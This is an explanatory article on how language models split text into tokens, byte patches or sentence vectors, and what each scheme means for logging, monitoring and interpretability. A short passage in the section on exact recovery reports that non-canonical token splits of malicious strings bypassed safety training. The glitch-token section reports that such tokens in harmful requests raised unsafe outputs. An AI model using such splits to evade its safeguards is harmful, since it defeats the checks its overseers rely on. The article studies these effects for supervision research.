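# Learned text units in language models: byte patches, sentence vectors and what they cost in readability

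## Text tokens and what can be checked because of them

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Most of these models work on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list that the developers draw up before training. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a run of spaces. Anyone who has the list can look up which characters a token stands for.

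Some research models do not use a fixed list of tokens. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer groups the raw bytes of a text into patches of varying length, and Meta's Large Concept Model predicts one vector (a fixed-length row of numbers) per sentence. Patches and sentence vectors are learned units. A trained encoder, a network that turns text into numbers, produces their content, so they cannot be looked up in a table. This matters for supervision because much of the current work of checking language models depends on reading their tokens. How much of that ability is lost without the list depends on how much the list contributed to it.

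### From text to numbers and back

Computers store text as bytes, each with one of 256 values. In UTF-8, the usual format, an English letter takes one byte and many other characters take two to four. A model could process text byte by byte, but the sequences would be long and require a lot of computation, so developers shorten them first. The most common method is byte-pair encoding, or BPE. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists models that use it, including OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and the first two generations of Anthropic's Claude.

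To build BPE's list of tokens, a program splits a sample of text into its smallest units, joins the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token, and repeats this until the list reaches the size the developers want. It saves the merges as an ordered set of rules. To encode a new text, a second program, the tokenizer, starts from the smallest units and applies the rules in order of priority until none fits, so the same text always gives the same tokens. Mistral-7B's list has 32,000 entries, while OpenAI's *gpt oss* reports 201,088 for the company's open-weight models.

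tiktoken is OpenAI's tokenizer, and the company's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* uses the example sentence "tiktoken is great!". The token list for GPT-4o mini turns its 18 characters into six token numbers: 83, 8251, 2488, 382, 2212, 0. Looking these up gives "t", "ikt", "oken", " is", " great" and "!" (a space usually belongs to the word after it), and joining the pieces restores the sentence byte for byte. The older list for GPT-4 also produces six tokens but splits the sentence in different places, starting with "t", "ik" and "token". Each number is only a position on a list, so 382 has no other connection to the word "is".

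Meaning enters at the next step, when the tokenizer's number selects a row from a table called the embedding. The table has one row for each token on the list, and each row is a vector (4,096 values in Llama 2-7B) that training adjusts. From there on, the network computes with vectors rather than text. The main network is a transformer, a stack of layers (32 in Llama 2-7B) that keeps one vector for each token position. In every layer, an attention step moves information between positions, and a feed-forward step transforms each position separately. After the last layer comes the unembedding, a matrix that also has one row per token. If h is the vector at the last position and uᵢ is the row for token i, the token's score is sᵢ = uᵢ · h, and its probability is pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). The software draws one token number from these probabilities, looks up its text, and starts the cycle again.

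### What the list holds together

A token model uses one list of units for three purposes: the log records tokens, the main network computes on tokens, and the software chooses the output in tokens. A model with learned units need not use the same units for all three. A patch model can choose its output byte by byte while its main network takes one step per patch. A sentence-vector model computes on vectors and predicts vectors, and a separate decoder then turns them into text that a log can record.

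Readable units are used for logging, monitoring and interpreting, which have different requirements. Logging means recording a model's inputs and outputs so that an investigator can later establish what happened or rerun the computation. The record has to be exact. Monitoring means having a person or a second program follow a model's text as it runs, in order to step in before harm occurs. Small inaccuracies rarely spoil monitoring, but delays and unreadable text do. Interpreting means explaining the network's internal states by linking vectors to things a person can name. A common tool for this is the logit lens. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren et al., 2024) explains that the lens takes a vector from a middle layer, treats it as the network's final state, and finds the token whose unembedding row fits it best. The result is readable only because each row is labelled with its token.

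Set out in full, the argument that giving up fixed tokens costs transparency has four premises:

1. A log of tokens recovers a model's input and output exactly.
2. The tokens in the log are the units on which the model computes.
3. Learned units break one or both of these properties.
4. No substitute restores them at an acceptable cost.

Exact recovery matters most for logging. The match between logged units and computed units matters most for interpretation, because it would let an observer label a state. The criticism of learned units may apply differently to patches and sentence vectors, since a patch still consists of bytes in a known order, whereas a sentence vector contains no text. Whether substitutes require too many resources is an empirical question, and a better decoder or a less resource-intensive log could change the answer.

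The argument compares learned units with tokens, so problems with tokens also weaken it. If token logs recover less than they seem to, or if tokens match the network's own units poorly, a model loses less by abandoning tokens.

### Exact recovery depends on what the log keeps

A log can store token numbers or text, but only the numbers are enough to recover both. Vieira and colleagues explain why formally. Let τ encode text into tokens and κ decode tokens into text. For every text σ, κ(τ(σ)) = σ, so encoding loses nothing. But for a token sequence δ, τ(κ(δ)) may not equal δ, because many sequences can decode to the same text. In GPT-2's vocabulary, "the" is token 1169, but tokens 400 ("th") and 68 ("e") also decode to "the". Even "Hello, world" has hundreds of possible splits, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the text.

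The tokenizer produces only one of these splits, the canonical one, so the training text never contains the others. A model can still generate them, because the formula for pᵢ gives every token a probability above zero. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) notes that models mostly keep to canonical sequences. This is true of individual tokens, but the exceptions add up over a whole text. When Vieira and colleagues ruled out non-canonical sequences for Llama 3.1-8B, its log-loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts) fell by about 1.4 bits per text. They prove that this fall equals −log₂ Z, where Z is the probability that a freely sampled output is canonical from start to finish. Z is then about 0.38, so most such outputs contain at least one non-canonical split.

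vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, a note from the developers of a program for running language models, has a plain case. A model writes "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING", the log keeps only the word, and somebody who encodes the word again later gets "HAV" and "ING". Chat software adds drift of its own: as LMSYS (2026) points out, rebuilding a prompt from stored messages can trim spaces or repack text, and the token numbers change with it. Sometimes even characters go missing. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) shows that a list with single-byte tokens lets a model produce byte sequences that are not valid UTF-8, and the decoding program must then stop, drop the bytes or put a substitute in their place. The remedy is cheap, at least for whoever runs the model. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) advises people who train models to keep the sampled numbers and never rebuild them from text, and vLLM now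 returns the numbers on request.

The difference between a model's token numbers and the text they spell out usually matters little to anyone but engineers. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave models familiar text in unfamiliar splits and found that stronger models coped better, and that tolerance fell as the split moved further from the canonical one. Splitting text into single characters even improved string and code tasks by up to 14%, and grouping digits from the right improved arithmetic on large numbers by 33%. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, found that tolerance varied widely between languages, models and tasks. They also cite earlier work in which unusual splits of malicious English strings got past a model's safety training. An investigator who had only the text of such an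 attack would see a request that the model should have refused, and might well fail to reproduce the result.

The confusion can also affect a model's own output. In word-replacement tasks, *Say Anything but This* (2026) found "phantom edits", where a model changed the token numbers but not the visible word.

### Fragments

Most entries on a token list are whole words, but *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, puts the share of word fragments at roughly 30–40%. BPE merges by frequency without regard to grammar, so the fragments are often odd. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing", and GPT-4o's splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into "ant", "idis", "est", "ablishment", "arian" and "ism".

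Tokens can be less readable in other scripts. One of OpenAI's examples is the Japanese birthday greeting お誕生日おめでとう, which has nine characters and takes up 27 bytes. GPT-2's tokenizer splits it into 14 tokens, and GPT-4o's splits it into eight. Even with GPT-4o's tokenizer, the second character is split across two tokens, neither of which is text by itself.

Splitting words and characters into fragments hardly matters for logging and monitoring, since people read the pieces joined together. It does matter for interpreting a model's internal states, because a researcher learns very little from a lens that returns "hing" or two of the three bytes of a character.

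### Glitch tokens

Some vocabulary entries that a person can easily read are nearly meaningless to the model. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) credits Rumbelow and Watkins with the first systematic account, in 2023, of tokens that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not repeat correctly. Researchers now call them glitch tokens, and the most famous is " SolidGoldMagikarp".

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, trace the problem to developers making the token list from one body of text and training the model on another. If a string is common in the first but rare in the second, it gets an entry whose embedding row training barely updates. BPE adds more such entries because it keeps the intermediate products of its merges. For example, GPT-2's list includes " TheNitrome", left over from building " TheNitromeFan", a user name. A comparison between two models supports this account.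 GPT-NeoX 20B, whose developers used the same collection of text for both, had 10 confirmed cases among 993 candidates. OLMo v1.7, which used GPT-NeoX's list but trained on other data, had 178 among 993.

To confirm a case, Land and Bartolo wrote prompts designed to make a model repeat the token, then checked whether the token's probability stayed below 1%. Typically, 0.1–1% of a model's vocabulary met this criterion.

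*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) reports a far higher figure. The team tested every entry on the token lists of ten open models, including versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8. Each model had to repeat the token's text, spell it and count its characters, and a token counted as a glitch if the model failed at any of these. On average 14.88% of entries failed, ranging from 11.86% for Qwen3.8-27B to 19.50% for Mistral-7B. This standard is broad, since a model that miscounts the letters in a word may still handle the word correctly in every other respect. Failure to repeat the text bears more directly on readability, and about 146,000 of the 1.84 million entries, or 8%, failed that test. That is still well above the earlier range, probably because Tang and colleagues counted a single wrong answer as a failure, whereas Land and Bartolo required a probability close to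 zero and left out tokens that hold only part of a character.

Whatever the right percentage, some of the failures involve strings that people type. In one of the study's examples, a model given "fort awesome" correctly described an icon library, but when given "fortawesome", which is a single token, it described a game about building forts. Tang and colleagues also cite user reports of such failures in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

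Their repair leaves the model untouched and replaces the number of a glitch token, such as "rastructure", with the numbers of healthy tokens that together spell the same text. The method finds these by searching the whole token list, and it fixed 85.10% of the glitch tokens. The researchers also inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and the share of unsafe responses fell from 23.4% to 6.1% after the repair. The text of the requests was identical before and after, so a transcript would not show why the responses changed, whereas a log of token numbers would. But a person who reads "fortawesome" in the log still cannot tell how badly the model represents it.

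### How models merge fragments into words

Each token in a model's log has its own position in the network, but the vector at that position does not keep representing that token alone, which complicates the claim that the model computes on the logged tokens. In the early layers, models combine the fragments of a word into something like a representation of the whole word, a process researchers call detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to 2022 work on neurons that responded to "Libertarian", which the model received as "Libert" and "arian".

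Kaplan and colleagues tested how often Llama 2-7B combines the fragments of a split word into a vector for the whole word. They took words that have their own entry in the model's vocabulary, split them artificially ("cats" into "ca" and "ts"), and compared the vector at the last fragment with every row of the embedding matrix. At layer 15, the nearest row was the whole word's in more than 80% of cases, and 93.2% of the words matched in at least one layer. Words without their own entry have no row to match, so the researchers placed the last fragment's vector in a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. For 77.4% of these words, the model succeeded with the vector from at least one layer.

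Busigin and Pinter (2026) worked out the mechanism in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They also split words that the list holds whole, and they scored each split by how closely the late-layer vector at its last fragment resembled the vector for the intact word, with 1 as a perfect match. "Poor", split into "po" and "or", scored 0.91, while "error", split into "err" and "or", scored 0.48. Both words end in the same fragment, so the difference must come from the first. For 6,409 such pairs, the researchers copied the output of a single attention step, in the second of the 32 layers, from the successful run into the failed one. This closed 53% of the gap, and the failed run began to build the other run's word.

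For pairs that share their first fragment instead, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, and copying the output of the same layer's feed-forward step closed 53%. So attention carries a signal from the earlier fragment to the last one, and the feed-forward step assembles the word there. In Llama 2-7B, the word is mostly assembled by layer 2 if it has two fragments and by layer 6 if it has six. The same pattern appeared in all twelve models examined, within the first 6–30% of the layers.

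Merging can fail, and its failures affect what the model writes. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts sensible continuations such as "technology", but when it is split into "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" had begun a new word. The model's top prediction matched its prediction for the intact word 78% of the time among the best-merged fifth of splits and 24% of the time among the worst-merged fifth. A simple linear test on early-layer vectors could tell good merges from bad ones with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that their method needs an intact version of each word for comparison, so it leaves out the rare words, technical terms and names that tokenizers actually split. The experiments also cover only English.

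These findings weaken the claim about computed units but do not refute it. The main network takes one step per logged token, but after the first few layers, its state at a given position often represents a whole word that appears in the log only as several tokens.

This limits how useful the unembedding is for interpretation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of "black hole". The unembedding has one row per token, so a token-based lens scores "black" and "hole" separately, and half of that evidence would also fit "black coffee". Averaging the two rows does not help, because "hole black" would then have the same vector. A researcher can ask the model to put its own state into words, much as Kaplan and colleagues did. But testing the answer by intervening on the network requires a vector for the whole concept, and the existing methods for getting one need a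 lot of preparation. A token list provides labels only for merged units that have their own entry.

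## The Byte Latent Transformer and its patches

The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) cuts text into patches based on how predictable the text is, whereas a tokenizer follows a fixed list. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024), a preprint from Meta and two American universities, describes the design and compares it with a token model trained on the same data.

Grouping bytes reduces computation. Most of the arithmetic in a large transformer happens in the feed-forward layers, which run once per position. Llama 3's tokens average 4.4 bytes, so a model that took one full step per byte would need more than four times as many steps as Llama 3. A BLT model runs its main network once per patch, and two small networks process the individual bytes, an encoder before the main network and a decoder after it. In the largest version, which has about 8 billion parameters (trained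 values), the main network has 32 layers and 6.4 billion parameters. The encoder has one layer and 20 million parameters, and the decoder has six layers and 120 million parameters.

### Cutting where the next byte is hard to guess

Earlier byte models used simpler rules to divide text into patches. MegaByte cuts after a fixed number of bytes, so the same word can be split differently each time it occurs. SpaceByte starts a patch after each space or similar character. This treats words consistently, but it does not suit every language or kind of text, and developers cannot adjust the patch length.

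BLT uses a third network to decide where to cut. This is a small byte-level language model with 100 million parameters and 14 layers, which developers train separately on the same kind of text. It looks at up to 512 preceding bytes and gives a probability to each of the 256 values that the next byte could have. Its only job is to measure how uncertain the next byte is. The measure is entropy:

H(xᵢ) = −Σᵥ p(v | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) · log p(v | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)

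Here xᵢ is the byte at position i, v runs over all possible byte values, and p is the small model's probability for v given the bytes so far. H is 0 if the model gives a single byte all the probability, log₂ 10 (about 3.32 bits) if it divides the probability evenly among ten digits, and 8 bits if it gives every byte value the same probability. The formula in the preprint lacks the minus sign, so as printed no entropy could exceed a positive threshold. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2025) restored the sign in the conference version of *Byte Latent Transformer*.

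The team tried two rules for turning entropies into boundaries:

- Global rule: byte xₜ starts a new patch if H(xₜ) > θg.
- Approximate monotonic rule: byte xₜ starts a new patch if H(xₜ) − H(xₜ₋₁) > θr.

The global rule starts a new patch wherever uncertainty about the next byte exceeds a threshold, θg, and the monotonic rule starts one wherever uncertainty rises by more than θr from one byte to the next. Within a word, each letter usually makes the next one easier to guess, so a sudden rise suggests that something new has begun. Developers set the threshold to get the average patch length they want on their training text. BLT-1B, a smaller model that Meta released, uses the global rule with a threshold of 1.335. In *Easy to anticipate, hard to compute*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) found that this model starts a patch at 25.5% of the bytes in worked solutions to school maths problems.

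The preprint illustrates the global rule with a sentence about *Game of Thrones* that ends in "a fantasy epic by George R.R. Martin." Entropy is high just before the "G" because almost any name could follow "by", so "G" starts a patch. Entropy is still high after the "G" because many names remain possible, so "e" starts another patch, leaving "G" as a patch by itself. After "Ge", the rest of the name is fairly predictable for the small model, so entropy stays below the threshold and the 17 bytes of "eorge R.R. Martin" form a single patch.

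No tokenizer would keep "eorge R.R. Martin" in its vocabulary, and it is a worse label for human readers than most fragments. The cut makes sense only as a way to allocate computation. Each new patch gives the decoder a fresh result from the main network. In this sentence, the two bytes that are hard to predict each get a fresh result, and the 16 easy bytes that follow reuse the second one.

Pagnoni and colleagues found that BLT predicted text better when the small model was larger and had a longer window, up to about 50 million parameters and 512 bytes. These changes also make the patch boundaries harder for a person to predict. If the small model looked at only a few preceding bytes, developers could replace it with a lookup table, and anyone could use the table to see why a boundary fell where it did.

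### From bytes to a patch vector

The encoder starts with an embedding table, as a token model does, but the table has only 256 rows, one per byte value. The row for "e" carries very little information, so the encoder adds vectors for the byte n-grams (strings of three to eight bytes) that end at the current byte. At the last letter of "by George", for example, the three-byte string is "rge", the six-byte string is "George", and the eight-byte string is "y George".

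There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible eight-byte strings, far too many for a table with one row each. BLT therefore computes a row number from the string itself. For an n-gram ending at byte bᵢ, the hash function is

Hash = (bᵢ + bᵢ₋₁·a + bᵢ₋₂·a² + … + bᵢ₋ₙ₊₁·aⁿ⁻¹) mod (number of rows)

where a is a ten-digit prime number. Each n-gram length has its own table Eₙ, and the vector for position i becomes

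eᵢ = xᵢ + E₃(Hash) + E₄(Hash) + … + E₈(Hash)

where xᵢ now stands for the byte's own row. The encoder then divides the sum by seven, the number of terms. Pagnoni and colleagues used 500,000 hash values, so unrelated strings can end up on the same row, a complication for anyone who wants to interpret these tables.

Adding the n-gram tables improved performance considerably in tests with 1-billion-parameter models, lowering the loss from 0.850 to 0.826 bits per byte. Bits per byte is the average number of bits a model would need to encode each byte of a text. Researchers use it to compare byte models with token models because, unlike a score per token, it does not depend on how long the tokens are.

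After the embeddings comes a transformer layer in which each byte can draw on up to 512 preceding bytes, including bytes from earlier patches. The encoder then combines the bytes of each patch into one vector by cross-attention, a form of attention in which one set of vectors collects information from another. First it makes a provisional patch vector by taking, for each dimension, the largest value among the patch's bytes (max-pooling) and passing the result through a learned matrix. From this vector it computes a query q, and from each byte i in the patch a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The weight on byte i is

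wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of the key vectors and j runs over the bytes of the same patch. The weighted sum of the values, multiplied by another learned matrix, is added to the provisional vector. For the patch "G" there is only one byte, and its weight is 1.

Even when a patch is a single letter, its vector represents more than that letter, because the n-gram tables and the transformer layer have already added information about the preceding text to the byte vector. Two patches with identical bytes therefore usually have different vectors, unlike two copies of a token, which start from the same embedding row. This means that even after training, it is impossible to make a table that lists one vector for each patch.

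### Writing text byte by byte

The main network works like the one in a token model. It takes the sequence of patch vectors, and each position can use the patches before it. But it has no unembedding, because there is no fixed list of patches to assign probabilities to. Instead, it outputs a vector at each position, from which the decoder predicts the bytes of the next patch.

The decoder uses cross-attention in the opposite direction, so bytes collect information from patch vectors. *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) describes which vector each byte can use. Most bytes use the main network's output for the previous patch. The last byte of a patch uses the output for its own patch, because the byte it predicts belongs to the next one. In the example, "G" is both the first and last byte of its patch, so the decoder uses the main network's output for "G"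 to predict "e". It uses the same output to predict every later byte up to the "n" of "Martin". The decoder's final layer gives scores to 256 byte values, and these are the only probabilities for text that the model produces.

To generate text, the decoder writes one byte at a time. After each byte, the small entropy model estimates how uncertain the next one is to decide whether a new patch starts there. If it does, the encoder turns the finished patch into a vector, the main network processes it, and the decoder uses the output to continue writing. Otherwise, the decoder writes the next byte without running the main network again.

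Running the main network once per patch saves less computation than one might expect from the patch length. For BLT-1B, Vera Zúñiga counts about 299 million arithmetic operations per byte for the encoder and decoder, another 199 million per byte for the entropy model, and 2,653 million per patch for the main network. At the default rate of about one patch per four bytes, the main network accounts for a little under 60% of the total. Writing one byte at a time is also slow because the computer must load the decoder's weights from memory for each byte.

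Kallini and colleagues therefore developed faster variants in 2026. In one, the decoder drafts 8 or 16 bytes without stopping at patch boundaries, and the full model then checks the draft and keeps it up to the first mistake. This cut estimated memory traffic by up to 77% with no loss in task performance. In another, the decoder fills in a block of masked bytes in parallel. With 16-byte blocks, this cut estimated memory traffic by 87–92%, but the model wrote worse code. These models limit patches to 8 bytes, so the 17-byte patch in the example could not occur in them.

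### Boundaries that stay where they are

During generation, the program has to decide at once whether the next byte starts a new patch, and it cannot wait for text that does not exist yet. This requires incremental patching. Let f be the function that marks each byte of a text x as the start of a patch or not. Patching is incremental if

f(x₍<ᵢ₎) = f(x)₍<ᵢ₎

where the subscript <i means "the part before position i". In words, cutting up the beginning of a text gives the same boundaries as cutting up the whole text and looking only at the beginning. Both entropy rules satisfy this, because H(xᵢ) depends only on the bytes before xᵢ. The program can even place a boundary before it knows which byte will follow.

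Byte-pair encoding is not incremental, because later text can change where earlier token boundaries fall. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares "Hello Wor!" with "Hello World!". A typical tokenizer splits the first into "Hello", " Wor" and "!", with a boundary after the "r". In the second, " World" is a single token, so there is no boundary after the "r", although the text up to that point is the same. This is not a problem while a token model generates, because it chooses whole tokens. But if a user's prompt ends in the middle of a word, its last token may be one that the full word would not have contained, which can lead to odd continuations.

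Incremental patching helps with supervision because later text cannot move a boundary once it is set. Bytes are also simpler to record exactly than tokens, since a text can be split into tokens in many ways but has only one UTF-8 byte sequence. A log of the bytes a BLT model receives and writes is therefore an exact record of its input and output, so the first premise of the argument against learned units still holds for patches. Invalid byte sequences remain possible, as they are with tokens.

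The second premise, that the model computes on the logged units, is less accurate. The main network runs one step per patch, and the bytes alone do not show where one patch ends and the next begins.

### The same words in different patches

Unlike a tokenizer's merge rules, an entropy rule can split the same phrase differently depending on what came before. Pagnoni and colleagues show this with a multiple-choice physics question in which the phrase "10 times, with an rms deviation of about" occurs four times. The first occurrence is split into many patches. For the next three, the small model already has the phrase in its window and can predict it, so most of the phrase falls into very large patches.

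Repetition thus reduces the number of steps that the main network spends on a text, an effect the researchers call entropy drift. This saves computation, but they suspected that it could harm reasoning, since a model needs to compare answer options that often differ in only a few words. For their largest training run with entropy patching, they reset the small model's context at every new line and used the monotonic rule, which is less prone to drift. The main network could still use the earlier lines.

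After training, the threshold was lowered from 0.6 to 0.1 for the benchmark tests. This produced more and shorter patches, which improved the scores but required more steps. The same weights can therefore process the same text in different units, depending on a setting that is not in the text.

Vera Zúñiga's experiments from October 2026 show that a small change in wording can move a patch boundary. They use BLT-1B and GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems with worked solutions, and raise the entropy threshold to about 3.36 bits, where only about 10% of bytes start a patch. After an equals sign, the small model predicts with near certainty that a digit will follow, but not which digit. Ten equally likely digits give only 3.32 bits of entropy, so the threshold is rarely passed and the computed number seldom starts a patch. In one solution about the price of neckties, none of the six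 computed numbers started a patch.

When Vera Zúñiga replaced "=" with "is", the share of these numbers at which a patch started rose from 18.9% to 65.7%. Either a word or a digit could follow "is", so entropy is higher there. The replacement also adds a byte, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but a second comparison, in Vera Zúñiga's *When the next byte's type is fixed* (2026), gave a similar result. In solutions rewritten as prose, the rule started a patch at 75.5% of the numbers that followed a plain space and at none that followed a dollar sign.

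Patch boundaries also affect the model's answers. Given the correct preceding text, BLT-1B got 76.8% of computed results exactly right at its default setting, but only 19.0% when 10% of bytes started a patch. Placing a boundary after every equals sign, with the same total number of patches, raised the 19.0% to 51.8%. Short additional training at the 10% setting narrowed the gap only slightly, to 32.9% with BLT-1B's own rule against 62.7% with the equals-sign rule. These figures come from a small model operating outside its normal range, and it solves only about 2% of the problems without help. When 25% of bytes start a patch, BLT-1B's own rule places a boundary at nearly all of the computed numbers. But the most efficient models that Pagnoni and colleagues trained have 8-byte patches, a rate of 12.5%, and at that rate the rule reached only 28% of the computed numbers. Failures at so few positions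 would barely change an average such as bits per byte.

The software implementation can also affect where patches begin. Hugging Face added BLT to its widely used Transformers library in September 2025, according to its documentation page *Byte Latent Transformer (BLT)*. Vera Zúñiga found that this version ignored the 512-byte limit on the small model's window. On the maths solutions, it started a patch at 28.4% of bytes, compared with 25.5% with the limit restored. The boundaries differ only after the first 512 bytes of a text, so a test on shorter texts would not reveal the error.

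The patch boundaries are deterministic, so a program can recompute them from the same bytes, small model and settings if someone recorded the settings. A reader cannot infer the boundaries from the text alone.

### The comparison with Llama 3

The main test in 2024 compared models of about 8 billion parameters, all trained on the same collection of text with the same amount of computation. The baseline was a token model with the architecture and 128,000-entry token list of Llama 3, trained on 1 trillion tokens. This model is not the Llama 3 that Meta released, which had far more training. One BLT model started patches at spaces, and two used entropy to set where patches started. The preprint has a single column for entropy patching, and only the conference version gives separate scores for the two entropy rules.

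| Test | BLT, monotonic rule | BLT, global rule | BLT, spaces | Llama 3 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the seven tests | 61.1 | 59.7 | 58.0 | 60.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 79.6 | 76.4 | 75.4 | 77.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 52.1 | 52.1 | 49.8 | 53.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 80.6 | 80.4 | 79.6 | 79.1 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 80.6 | 81.3 | 81.1 | 80.7 |
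| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 58.1 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 41.8 | 42.2 | 37.6 | 40.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 35.4 | 29.3 | 27.4 | 31.1 |
| Mean length of a patch or token in training, in bytes | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 4.4 |

With the monotonic rule, BLT averaged 61.1 against the baseline's 60.0. It scored higher on four tests and lower on ARC-Challenge, MMLU and, by a tenth of a point, PIQA. With the global rule, it scored slightly below the baseline. Pagnoni and colleagues attribute this to structured tasks such as MMLU, where repetition makes the patches long. Space patching scored 58.0, but its longer patches require fewer steps.

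A lead of 1.1 points is weak evidence that patches beat tokens. More than half of the lead comes from HumanEval, and the table gives no margins of error. The models also used equal computation in training but not in the tests, where the lower threshold gave the entropy models extra steps. The comparison does support the more modest claim that a model without a token list could match one with a list at this size. No byte model had done that before in a comparison with matched computation.

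The case for patches is stronger when computation per byte is limited. Longer patches mean fewer steps, so developers can use the saved computation for a larger main network. A token model can lengthen its tokens only so far, because longer tokens require a longer list. Llama 3's list is four times as long as Llama 2's, but its tokens average 4.4 bytes, up from 3.7. Pagnoni and colleagues compared a 3.6-billion-parameter token model with a 6.6-billion-parameter BLT model that used 8-byte patches and needed the same arithmetic per byte. The token model did better with little training, but BLT overtook it at around 1 trillion bytes, 2.5 times the amount that would be optimal for the token model. At equal size, 8-byte patches would save nearly half of the arithmetic when the model runs. These arithmetic counts are theoretical, and the researchers caution that their software may be slower in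 practice than software written for token models.

### Misspellings, letters and rare languages

A model that receives bytes should handle damaged text better than a token model, because a typing error changes only a byte or two but can change how the whole text is split into tokens. The team tested this by altering HellaSwag in five ways: dropping a tenth of the characters, repeating some characters, randomising upper and lower case, capitalising everything, and capitalising everything with a space between all characters. BLT averaged 64.3 on the altered versions and the baseline averaged 56.9, although they were only 1.5 points apart on the original test.

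Llama 3.1, a token model trained on 16 times as much text, also averaged 64.3, and it did better than BLT on the spaced-out capitals. Token models can therefore become robust to noise if they are trained on much more text.

The difference was larger on CUTE, a benchmark that tests whether models can spell words, swap letters and compare spellings. BLT scored 54.1 and the baseline 27.5. BLT spelled words correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the baseline. It did worse at deleting a word from a sentence, scoring 56.1 against the baseline's 75.5, and slightly worse at inserting one. Even with direct access to bytes, BLT swapped two letters correctly in only 11.5% of cases.

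Llama 3.1 scored 20.0 on CUTE, and the researchers conclude that more data does not readily teach a token model about characters. That conclusion is doubtful, because Llama 3.1 scored 0.0 on two tasks that offer a choice between two words, where guessing would be right about half the time. It probably failed to answer in the expected form, and the researchers say that token models might do better with other prompts. *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a CUTE score of 75.2 for Qwen3.8-27B, a later token model, without step-by-step reasoning. Qwen3.8-27B is much larger than the 2024 BLT, so comparing their scores does not show which design is better, but its score does show that a token model can learn to spell.

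BLT translated better than the baseline mainly for languages with little training text. On a word-overlap score from 0 to 100, it averaged 14.0 for translation into English, against the baseline's 12.1. From Bengali, it scored 12.7 against 4.7. The averages were closer for translation from English into other languages, at 6.4 for BLT and 5.9 for the baseline, and BLT did clearly worse on some widely used languages, including Vietnamese, where it scored 23.7 against 28.4.

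### Turning token models into byte models

Training from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Pagnoni and colleagues also tried to reuse an existing token model. They copied the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, without the embeddings, into BLT's main network and added a new encoder and decoder. They then trained the whole model on 220 billion tokens' worth of text, with a lower learning rate for the copied layers so they would change slowly.

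On MMLU, the converted model scored 63.7, close to the original's 66.3 and far above the 25.2 of a BLT model trained from scratch on the same amount of text. Much of the original's knowledge evidently survived the conversion. Other abilities declined more. ARC-Easy fell from 83.4 to 66.6, about the same score as the model trained from scratch, while ARC-Challenge fell from 55.2 to 45.8 and MBPP from 47.2 to 38.2.

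Later conversions worked better. Minixhofer and colleagues converted Olmo 3 7B, an open token model, into a patch model called Bolmo. The conversion used 39.3 billion tokens of training text, less than 1% of the usual amount for training a model. Bolmo scored 16.5 points higher than a 7-billion-parameter BLT on science and mathematics tasks, though some of that gap is probably due to the quality of Olmo 3. Minixhofer and colleagues noted that every leading language model still used tokens as of December 2025.

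In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues removed the patches as well. They cut the token list of Qwen3.8-27B from 248,320 entries to 384, of which 256 are the byte values, and continued training without changing the main network's design. They detected no difference from the original on four of the benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and programming, but the model lost 4 to 6 points on three others. Each byte in the log corresponds to exactly one step of the main network, so the readable text matches the network's steps more closely than it usually does in models that use patches or tokens. But the model writes Chinese at about a quarter of the original's speed and takes 6.5 times as long to process a 64,000-byte prompt.

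## Models that learn where to cut the text

The Byte Latent Transformer takes its patch boundaries from a separate entropy model, which developers train beforehand and then freeze. If that model fails to start a patch where one would help, as happened with many computed numbers, the main network's errors cannot correct it. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) introduced H-Net, which also has a small encoder, a large main network and a small decoder, but places the boundaries with a routing module inside the model. Training adjusts this router together with everything else, using the model's errors in predicting the next byte.

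Patches cut by a learned router are harder to explain in one respect than patches cut by an entropy threshold. The threshold starts a new patch where the next byte is hard to guess, but the router has no stated rule, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether its boundaries follow a pattern that a person could describe.

### How H-Net learns a yes-or-no decision

H-Net's encoder turns each byte into a vector that also carries information about the preceding text. From the vector at byte t, the router computes a query qₜ and a key kₜ with two learned matrices. It then compares each byte's query with the key of the byte before:

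pₜ = ½ · (1 − cos(qₜ, kₜ₋₁))

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so pₜ lies between 0 and 1. The model places a boundary at byte t if pₜ is at least 0.5. The design assumes that neighbouring vectors differ most where the context changes, for example between two words.

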